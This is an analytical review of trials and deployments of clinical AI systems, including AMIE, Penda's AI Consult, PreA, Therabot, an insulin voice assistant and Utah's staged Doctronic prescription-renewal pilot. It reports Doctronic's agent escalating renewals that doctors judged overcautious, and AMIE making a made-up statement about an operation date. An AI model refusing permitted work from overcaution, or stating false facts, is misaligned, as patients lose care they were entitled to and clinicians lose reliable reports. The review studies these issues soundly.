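The three remarks come from the March 2026 preprint. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October, and Google announced it in Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement.

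The two counts probably cover different things. The preprint counts remarks that supervisors made to patients during the chat or at the end of it. The larger figure may also include smaller additions from the conversation afterwards, when supervisors were supposed to clear up any errors. "As many as six" also suggests that the categories overlap, so one chat could be counted twice. The made-up statement is probably the misdated operation, the only factual error among the three remarks. Yesil writes that supervisors reported frequent additions, which seems too strong for either count, since even six chats would be about 6% of the total.

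The higher count is the more cautious choice for judging safety. Six corrections in 98 chats are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. Both counts are consistent with there being no safety stops, because a supervisor could correct a wrong date without considering it dangerous. But the corrections mean that Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE's interview plus a doctor's help. Two of the three remarks in the preprint concerned emergencies, where an unsupervised mistake could do the most harm.

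The finding that no chat was stopped also depends on the supervisors' judgement. "Potential for clinical harm" has no exact threshold, and only one doctor watched each chat, so another doctor might have stopped a chat that the supervisor allowed to continue. A second doctor could read the transcripts and mark where they would have intervened, to show how much the result depends on who was supervising.

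### Who took part and who read the output

The patients were at lower risk than those who would use an agent open to everyone. Clinic staff had already determined that none of them needed emergency care, so the study gave AMIE very few chances to make an agent's most dangerous error, which is to reassure someone who needs an ambulance. The study also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Participants had to have a single main complaint, speak English as their primary language, and have a computer or other device larger than a phone.

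Even after this screening, two people who started a chat turned out to want help with something other than the complaint in their booking. One case involved pregnancy and the other mental health, and both patients left the study. This was a minor problem with a supervisor present, but an agent working alone would have to detect that a patient is outside its permitted range.

The participants also differed from the clinic's usual patients. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. About half of the participants were under 50, whereas more than half of all visits were by people over 60. More than half of the participants felt extremely confident about filling in medical forms. Older patients and those who struggle with forms may give an agent less complete answers, so the results could be worse across the whole clinic.

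It is also uncertain how often AMIE's output influenced a visit. Clinicians completed surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of these they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. That leaves 44 visits, fewer than half of the 98, in which a clinician is known to have read either. Live Well News reports that the material helped them prepare in 33 of those 44. An error in a summary could not have misled a clinician who never opened it, so the study is a weaker test of the summaries than of the chats.

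AMIE's influence on clinicians could also have inflated its measured accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis was presumptive, meaning that no diagnostic test confirmed it. If AMIE's list had persuaded the clinician in one of these cases, the chart would contain AMIE's own suggestion, and the reviewers would count it as correct. Hiding AMIE's output from the reviewers doesn't prevent this, because the clinician had already seen it. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the presumptive cases, which fits this concern, but those cases may also have been easier, since many minor complaints clear up without tests. Accuracy remained high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, so this influence probably doesn't explain most of the result.

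### Two base models and no comparison group

After 50 chats, AMIE had become slow because the research system lacked computing power. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a minimal loss of performance. This was a reasonable practical choice, but it means the headline results combine two systems.

With no safety stops in 100 chats, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the true rate at about 3%. For each base model separately, with no stops in 50 chats, the bound is about 6%. Pooling the chats assumes that the two versions are equally safe, and 50 chats with each are too few to establish that. Both bounds apply only to patients like these and to stops as these supervisors defined them. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 chats with no stops, or about 20 years at the study's pace of 100 patients in about eight months.

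Google Research calls the study a crucial milestone. It showed that patients will complete such an interview and that a clinic can supervise it closely. Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat and stayed more positive after the visit. In interviews, some described AMIE as empathetic and said it had helped them organise their thoughts, though they also worried about privacy and how it would handle complex or high-risk problems. The participants had volunteered and received $25 or, later in the study, $50, so they may have been more open to the technology than other patients.

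Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group of similar patients without it. The study therefore can't separate AMIE's effect from that of preparing for a visit, although the title of Google's announcement suggests that AI could improve relationships between patients and doctors. A patient who spends half an hour writing down symptoms for a nurse, or filling in a good questionnaire, might also arrive better prepared. The study also can't show whether AMIE led to more tests, fewer missed diagnoses or better health.

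## Randomised trials in clinics

A randomised trial supplies the comparison group that the AMIE study lacked. Patients are randomly assigned to receive care with or without the AI system. The two groups should then be otherwise alike, so the system is the most likely cause of any difference in their health. Few systems built on language models have gone through such a trial. One of the most informative trials took place in Kenya, although it tested a system that advises clinicians rather than an agent.

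### The trial at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often has no specialist to consult. One officer's team may see five or six patients an hour, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

The tool on trial, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as the officer fills in the record. It then shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. Michigan Public describes a case in which an officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. AI Consult showed a yellow box with a prompt to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. AI Consult doesn't choose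 its own steps and can't question the patient, and the officer makes every decision.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a cluster-randomised trial in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups of patients at random, and each group here was all the patients of one officer. Randomising patients individually would have meant switching the tool on and off between consultations, and officers would have applied what they learned from its alerts to patients they saw without it. Of the 103 officers, 52 had the tool and 51 used the same record system without it. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who phoned them three and 14 days later knew which group the officer was in.

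The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the officer was in.

The analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%), but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the two percentages, while Michigan Public reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in failures. Both add that the difference was not statistically significant.

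### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

This is probably because the two groups of officers were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, while at Pipeline only 90 of 675 did. If patients at some clinics are sicker or less able to get a follow-up appointment, their failures will count mostly against whichever group saw most of the patients there.

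An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.75%) |

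The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from Clinic A. The statistical model in the Kenyan trial corrects for this by comparing patients within clinics. It also allows for differences between officers, so that one officer with many patients and many failures does not dominate the result.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not independent of each other, because the statistical model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all the clinics.

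The range of plausible effects matters more than the direction of the estimate. In a clinic where 20 in every 1,000 treatments fail, an odds ratio between 0.55 and 1.08 corresponds to between about nine fewer failures and about two more. A second model in the trial report gives a range from 13 fewer to one more, with a best estimate of five fewer. These figures make a large increase in failures unlikely and a modest reduction quite possible. The trial was big enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but one of its researchers told Michigan Public that confirming a smaller benefit might take about 139,000 patients.

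Some features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and may have discussed cases. A configuration error also briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the tool, which affected 45 consultations. Penda already audited its officers' work regularly, so it had less room for improvement than an ordinary clinic.

### Notes, prescriptions and harm

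The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the note. This is the clearest benefit in the trial, but it's hard to know how much of it reached patients, because officers could copy parts of GPT-4o's suggestions into the record. The panel may sometimes have been grading the model's wording instead of the officer's care.

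Prescribing differed little between the groups. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% in the tool group received an antibiotic, compared with 79% in the control group. Six of 30 malaria prescriptions in the tool group lacked a positive test, as did seven of 29 in the control group. These subgroups are too small to rule out a useful effect. In an analysis added after the trial, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool. The tool cost four cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system.

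One result went in the opposite direction. Officers with the tool classified 50% of the patients they assessed as at risk of type 2 diabetes, against 54% in the control group. The researchers suggest that the tool had recognised some of these patients as already diabetic, which would move them out of the at-risk category. The published counts give this little support, since almost the same number of patients were diagnosed with diabetes in each group (32 and 33). The difference could also be due to chance, because the team tested many secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. The practical effect was probably small in any case, because officers in both groups tested only 5 to 6% of at-risk patients for diabetes.

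There were 33 serious adverse events, comprising 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. With no attributed events among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly one in 1,600 on the rate of serious adverse events caused by the tool, provided the reviewers would have recognised every such event. Harm is difficult to recognise when it results from the tool reassuring an officer who might otherwise have looked further.

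Comparing the two groups avoids having to attribute each event, but it gives a much less precise answer. Fourteen patients in the tool group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with nearly double the odds of serious harm. The trial's abstract describes the tool as safe, but its discussion section correctly cautions that finding no difference does not prove equal safety.

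### Good alerts, partly followed

The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 91.8% as safe and appropriate, either definitely (49.4%) or mostly (42.4%). It rated 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and the rest as neutral.

Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases. The panel also judged whether each officer's decision to follow or not follow the advice was justified, and in 71.6% of cases it thought not. A breakdown by response, taken from the trial's flow diagram, shows where the disagreement lay:

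| What the officer did | Cases | Panel thought it justified | Panel thought it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Most of the unjustified decisions came from officers who did some of what the tool recommended. An officer might have added a missing blood pressure reading but kept a doubtful prescription. The review does not record why officers left some of the advice unfollowed. Some advice may have arrived after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and some may have called for a test the patient couldn't afford. A panel reading the file later would have had trouble seeing either reason.

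Officers ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, so automation bias was evidently not the main problem. The trial is a limited test of GPT-4o's medical judgement because it measured the effect of advice that officers mostly followed only in part.

An agent that carried out its own recommendations would avoid this loss, but no officer would be there to reject the bad ones. About one in 24 of the reviewed recommendations was unsafe or inappropriate. The proportion for an agent could be higher or lower, because the panel reviewed only red alerts. It didn't check how often the tool showed green when it should have warned the officer, an error that nobody in the clinic would notice.

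### Fewer errors without better outcomes

An earlier study at Penda seems to contradict the trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda presented the study as a quality improvement project, but officers within each clinic were randomly assigned to the two groups. OpenAI funded the study, and some OpenAI staff took part in the analysis.

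A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and only about 39% of patients answered.

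Despite their different headlines, both studies found better ratings from physicians, and neither found a clear difference in how patients fared.

The limited effect of most errors helps to explain this. The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, and the published figures imply that raters found such errors in roughly 57% of visits without it and 50% with it. Since only about 4% of patients still felt unwell, most of these errors can't have had a lasting effect within the week. Many patients in primary care have infections that clear up whatever the officer prescribes. If one in 20 of the prevented errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about four failures per 1,000 patients. That is close to the later trial's best estimate of five, but too few for that trial to confirm.

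In 2025, Penda also worked much harder to get officers to use the tool. Managers coached them, told them how they compared with colleagues, and praised those who acted on alerts. At the start, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who never saw the alerts, but their share later fell to 20%. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. The later trial added no such incentives, so its results are closer to what a clinic would get by simply installing the software.

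Learning may also have narrowed the gap in the trial. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who used it, so they seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes. The trial began in the same network four days after that rollout ended, so some of its control group had probably just spent up to 11 weeks using the tool and kept the habits they had learned.

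Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). A patient with a virus may be satisfied with an antibiotic they didn't need, so an outcome based on return visits can count against an officer who correctly refuses to prescribe one.

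Reviewers judged two deaths in the 2025 study potentially preventable, and both involved problems that the study's averages don't show. In the control group, AI Consult ran in the background without showing officers its output. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the tool had raised several red alerts that the officer could not see, which illustrates the ethical problem with running a tool silently. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died although the tool had recommended oxygen. This was a failure of the display rather than the model, because red alerts were not reliably visible early in the rollout, though nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

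### A chatbot before the specialist

The trial most similar to the AMIE study took place at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go straight to a specialist without seeing a primary care doctor. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA. It interviews the patient by text or voice and writes a report for the specialist, with up to three possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. It can choose its questions but can't order or prescribe anything.

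The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go to the specialist without it. They analysed 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists. The interview took about three and a half minutes, and specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone, 29% less than the 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Patients also found communication easier, rating it 3.99 out of 5 on average compared with 3.44.

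Specialists rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, against 1.73 in the control group. This was a weak comparison because the control report contained only the patient's age and sex. Comparing the chatbot's report with a form filled in by a nurse would have better tested whether the chatbot itself was useful. The patients knew whether they had used PreA, which may have raised their ratings too.

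The trial did not measure whether anyone's health improved. A consultation might be shorter because the doctor had the key facts sooner, or because the doctor stopped asking questions. The usual visit at the hospital lasts four and a half minutes, so the second possibility is worth checking directly, for example by counting the diagnoses missed over the following months.

Tao and colleagues tested for automation bias by training a classifier to tell the notes of specialists who had received PreA's report from the notes of those who had not. It did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions, but it is weaker than that because specialists had left roughly a quarter to a third of the relevant entries blank, and a blank entry can't show what influenced the doctor. The notes would also look alike if PreA usually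 suggested what the doctor would have written anyway, even if doctors copied its rare mistakes.

Patients did about as well with PreA alone as with staff help. The researchers conclude that the chatbot can operate autonomously, but the trial supports this only in the sense that patients could manage the conversation by themselves. A specialist still saw every patient afterwards, so the trial did not test what would happen if PreA's advice were final.

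### Treatment by conversation

Developers at Dartmouth College in the US built Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, to provide therapy through text conversations. They wanted to reach people who have no therapist, since the country has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

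In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned the participants to the chatbot, Therabot, or to a waiting list. Dartmouth reports significant improvements in Therabot users' symptoms. According to ScienceBlog, these users spent an average of six hours with the chatbot, about as long as eight therapy sessions, and nearly 75% had no other treatment during this time.

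Therabot was more independent than PreA in that no clinician reviewed its replies before patients read them. A bad reply can immediately harm someone in crisis, so staff monitored the conversations and were ready to intervene. The trial therefore tested a chatbot backed by a safety team, as the AMIE study had. Heinz warned that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

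The waiting list also makes the benefit hard to interpret, because people who use a new treatment get attention and a reason for hope that people on a waiting list don't. A comparison with a self-help course, or with a chatbot that talks about unrelated topics, would show how much of the improvement came from the therapy. But a waiting list is a realistic comparison for people who would otherwise have no care.

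### Insulin doses by voice

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested the oldest and simplest of these systems, which is also the only one allowed to change a drug dose. Their study, *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, included 32 patients with type 2 diabetes at four Stanford clinics. Half received a smart speaker that asked each day about their blood sugar and insulin use, and then told them what dose to take.

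Each patient's clinician first approved a protocol with a starting dose, a target range and instructions for changing the dose. The speaker interpreted the patient's spoken answers, but fixed rules determined the next dose, so the same answers would always have led to the same dose. The rules also included emergency steps for very high or low blood sugar.

Patients with the speaker reached their target after a median of 15 days, while fewer than half of those in usual care reached it during the eight-week trial. By the end, 13 of the 16 patients with the speaker had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. The speaker group had 11 episodes of mild low blood sugar, and the usual-care group had 10. The system handled all 11 episodes in the speaker group by lowering the dose.

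Neither group had a severe episode, but only 16 patients used the speaker, so the true risk of one over eight weeks could still be almost one in five. The trial is good evidence that the method works, but it provides almost no information about rare harm.

Most of the benefit probably came from frequent adjustment. The speaker changed each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, while patients in the control group averaged 1.6 changes and about one clinic visit. A nurse who phoned every few days might have achieved the same result at a higher cost.

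Another insulin trial supports this reading. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of an AI calculator that adapted mealtime doses to each patient with type 1 diabetes. Each patient used it for 12 weeks and an ordinary dose calculator for another 12. Among the 33 patients analysed, the AI calculator did not improve blood sugar. Patients accepted 79% of its recommended mealtime doses, compared with 94% of the ordinary calculator's, so some of its potential benefit may have been lost in the same way as at Penda.

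The four main systems differed a good deal in what they were allowed to do:

| System | What it could do | Human check | Care in the control group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Comment on an officer's notes | The officer made every decision | The same record system without the tool | No significant difference in treatment failure |
| PreA | Interview patients and recommend diagnoses, tests and treatment | A specialist saw every patient | A specialist with a nearly blank report | Consultations 29% shorter |
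| Therabot | Treat patients through conversation | Staff monitored the chats and could step in | A waiting list | Symptoms improved |
| Insulin speaker | Change the daily dose | A clinician approved the rules beforehand | Usual care, with about one visit in eight weeks | Target dose reached much sooner |

No system in these trials combined broad discretion with the power to prescribe. PreA and Therabot could generate their own replies but couldn't order tests or drugs. The insulin speaker could change a dose but had no discretion over the amount. A clinical agent that renews prescriptions or orders scans on its own judgement would have both discretion and power, so success in any of these trials is weak evidence of how safely it would act.

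### Trials still to report

In February 2026 Google Research announced a randomised study comparing its conversational AI with standard clinical practice. The study, a collaboration with Included Health, a US company that provides care by video and phone, will recruit consenting patients across the country. Google Research says the study has since received ethics approval, and Google has described it as launched. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

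This study could supply the comparison group that the Boston work lacked. The announcement leaves out details that will determine how much the study can show about safety, including the number of patients, the main outcome and whether a clinician reviews the AI's advice before the patient acts on it.

Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a much larger experiment that randomly assigned 13,917 participants to talk to one of five experimental AI agents, which interviewed them about their symptoms and assessed possible diagnoses. Because everyone used an agent, the experiment can show which of the five did best but not whether people are better off with one than without. The conversations were for research, not care.

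There appears to be no published randomised trial in which a language-model agent diagnosed and treated patients without a clinician's review. Evidence for such use has to come from trials of more limited systems and from the weaker study designs described earlier.

### The trial literature as a whole

Randomised trials are a very small part of the research on clinical agents. Xu and colleagues found only six prospective studies among the 223 they surveyed, so even if all six had been randomised, the share would be under 3%. Older kinds of medical AI have been tested in more trials, though these often measure intermediate results rather than patients' health. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (Yadav and Gupta, 2026) lists seven representative studies of AI in cancer, one of which was a randomised trial that tested the system's effect on care. The trial showed that AI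 helped doctors find more growths during bowel examinations, but it did not show that fewer people died of cancer. Because the reviewers selected the seven studies as examples, they can't be used to estimate how common randomised trials are.

Most of the trials took place within a single institution or share researchers with another trial. The Kenyan trial used 16 clinics, but one company ran them all and had helped to develop the tool. The insulin trial used four clinics at one university. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the second Chinese chatbot trial, shares many of its researchers with the PreA trial. A trial by a different team in another country would add more than another trial at the same sites.

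Favourable results are common, but journals and researchers tend to publish them more readily than disappointing ones. Results also seem to depend on the care the control group receives. Therabot and the insulin speaker both improved patients' health, but Therabot's control group was on a waiting list and the speaker's had about one clinic visit in eight weeks. AI Consult and the adaptive insulin calculator were tested against stronger controls, Penda's closely audited officers and a calculator that already worked, and neither produced a clear improvement. Four trials are too few to establish a pattern, but a clinic whose nurses already adjust insulin by phone every week should expect a smaller benefit from the speaker than the Stanford trial found.

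## Staged release: Utah's prescription pilots and other deployments

None of the trials in the previous section tested an agent that could prescribe on its own judgement. In January 2026, the US state of Utah opened a service meant to move in stages towards this kind of prescribing.

### How staged release works

Staged release begins with a written scope that lists what the agent may do and for whom. In the first stage, a clinician reviews each decision before it takes effect, so an error that the clinician notices never reaches the patient. In the second, the agent acts and a clinician reviews every decision afterwards. An error can then reach a patient, but the clinician should find it soon. In the last stage, clinicians review only a sample of decisions. The operator also needs rules for moving to the next stage and for moving back, preferably with numerical thresholds set before the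 first stage begins.

Moving from full review to sampling can let a fault go unseen for months. Suppose a software update makes an agent approve five wrong renewals among 1,000 a month. A reviewer who reads every case will see all five. If reviewers read a random 5%, the chance that a month's sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With a 10% sample, it is about 41%. On average, the fault would go unseen for more than four months with the 5% sample and more than two with the 10% sample.

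### What Doctronic's agent may do

Doctronic, a US company with a free health chatbot, wanted its agent to renew prescriptions, which Utah law reserves for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for one company for a limited time if the regulator of that profession agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

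The agent may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a drug or change a dose. The attached list of eligible drugs has 192 entries, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives, but no controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

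A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and checks Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the agent asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, then approves the renewal or escalates the request. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

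The laboratory exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, although the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to it, and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, for which the memorandum proposes requiring a blood test. Including these drugs weakens the office's argument that the list already omits the drugs for which a full health record would matter most.

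### Which 250 renewals doctors check first

Accounts of the first phase differ. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary from January, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement requires review for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the difference to a change in the contract. The pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each medication group advances separately after 250 of its own, if the office approves.

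The change is an improvement. Five of the 192 listed drugs are in the group that prevents blood clots, where a wrong renewal can cause serious bleeding. If patients had requested all the drugs equally often, doctors would have checked only six or seven such renewals among the first 250. If doctors check 250 renewals from this group and find no serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the group's rate of serious errors. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before every group has moved to the next stage. But these won't all be independent, because a patient who takes three drugs can now count three times.

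Sources also conflict on the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks 10% of cases in that phase. Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the agent issues it, and sampling starts only in the third phase, at 5 to 10% a month. In April 2026, the state gave the medical board an account of the second phase similar to the agreement's. Unless the parties have changed this term as well, Fierce Healthcare's figure applies to the third phase.

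The agreement is much vaguer about what counts as success, listing measures such as how often doctors agree with the agent but setting no pass mark. A later pilot with Legion Health, whose agent renews psychiatric prescriptions, does have pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the agent in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second.

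Under the office's stated policy, a pilot that misses a benchmark can't advance. The office can change or end the Doctronic pilot at any time, but the agreement doesn't specify an error rate that would return it to an earlier phase. Officials would have to decide that after something had gone wrong, with patients already relying on the service.

### Five months of results, per 100 requests

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* give them as percentages of different groups, which are hard to compare. Converted to 100 typical requests, they look like this:

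| The agent's decision | The doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought it overcautious | 9 |

The agent recommended renewal in 72 cases, and the first doctor questioned about six of them. The agreement rate for renewals is 91% based on the first doctor alone, or 97% if the second doctor's opinion counts.

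The higher figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 66 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, another six would have been in dispute.

Either figure would fail Legion's 98% test, though the test may be too strict. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. If two doctors agree on about nine renewals in ten, an agent can't reach 98% just by being as good as a doctor. It would have to handle only easy cases or learn its reviewers' habits. Legion's drug list is shorter and may contain more easy cases.

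The nine overcautious escalations matter less for safety, since a doctor still dealt with the request. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state is in no hurry and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. A change that lets the agent approve those nine requests may also let it approve some of the 19 that did need a doctor. The completed reviews would then apply to an older, more cautious version of the agent.

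Doctronic's own physicians made all these judgements, and the company needs good results to advance. The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state has started an independent evaluation and plans to have a third party validate the reported data. These steps are the right remedy, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Why agreement is not a health outcome

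The reviewing doctors used the information the agent had gathered to decide whether a renewal was appropriate. If the agent failed to ask an important question, the interview might still look complete to the doctor.

The breathless patient from the earlier sections now takes a blood thinner, and two common ones, apixaban and rivaroxaban, are on Doctronic's list. Suppose she has noticed black stools when she requests a renewal. The agent asks only whether she has had any side effects, and she answers no because she doesn't connect the stools with the drug. The agent recommends renewal, the doctor approves it, and the case counts as agreement, even though she may be bleeding internally.

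To guard against this, the office's memorandum of May 2026 proposed that the agent be required to ask about specific signs of bleeding, including black stools, before renewing a blood thinner, and to send the case to a doctor if any answer was positive. It also proposed an initial 30-day supply, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. The proposals came four months after the service opened, while doctors were still checking every renewal. There was therefore time to add these safeguards before the agent acted alone, which is a good argument for releasing it in stages.

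The agent can still lack relevant information even if it asks every question well. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient's kidney function has worsened since the last prescription or whether a hospital doctor stopped the drug last week. The agent and the reviewer can miss the same fact because neither has the patient's full record.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, raised a broader version of this objection in June. It wants independent evaluations to measure whether the agent misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or does worse for underserved groups. Agreement rates can detect at most the wrong approvals and refusals, and only when the reviewer is right.

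Early evidence on patients is limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found potential weaknesses under adversarial use. Doctronic's analysis rated the disagreements between its agent and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

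The possible benefit is large. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. But many people who use the service would have obtained a renewal elsewhere. To show a benefit, the state would need to know how many would otherwise have gone without their drugs, which it can't learn from the pilot because there is no comparison group.

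### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. Its main medical argument was that clinicians use renewals to reassess patients, and may adjust the dose, spot a side effect or notice that the drug has stopped working. Patients who keep renewing without this reassessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

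The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. State officials also said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data.

This was a fair answer about phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when no doctor will see most renewals beforehand. The US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made that point in May, objecting that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

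In its memorandum, the office addresses the medical argument more directly, pointing out that ordinary renewals often get little thought. A covering doctor may look only briefly at each request in a queue, and pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. If renewals usually work this way, the board is comparing the agent with an ideal rather than with ordinary practice. The office concedes, however, that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine them, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's agent handles.

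The office considered requiring access to each patient's health record, or a free video appointment for those without one. It instead recommended strongly encouraging this while letting patients decline. A strict rule would have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Accepting less information in order to include them is reasonable while doctors check every renewal, but it becomes harder to defend in phase three, when patients with no record and no regular doctor would also have nobody else to notice a mistake.

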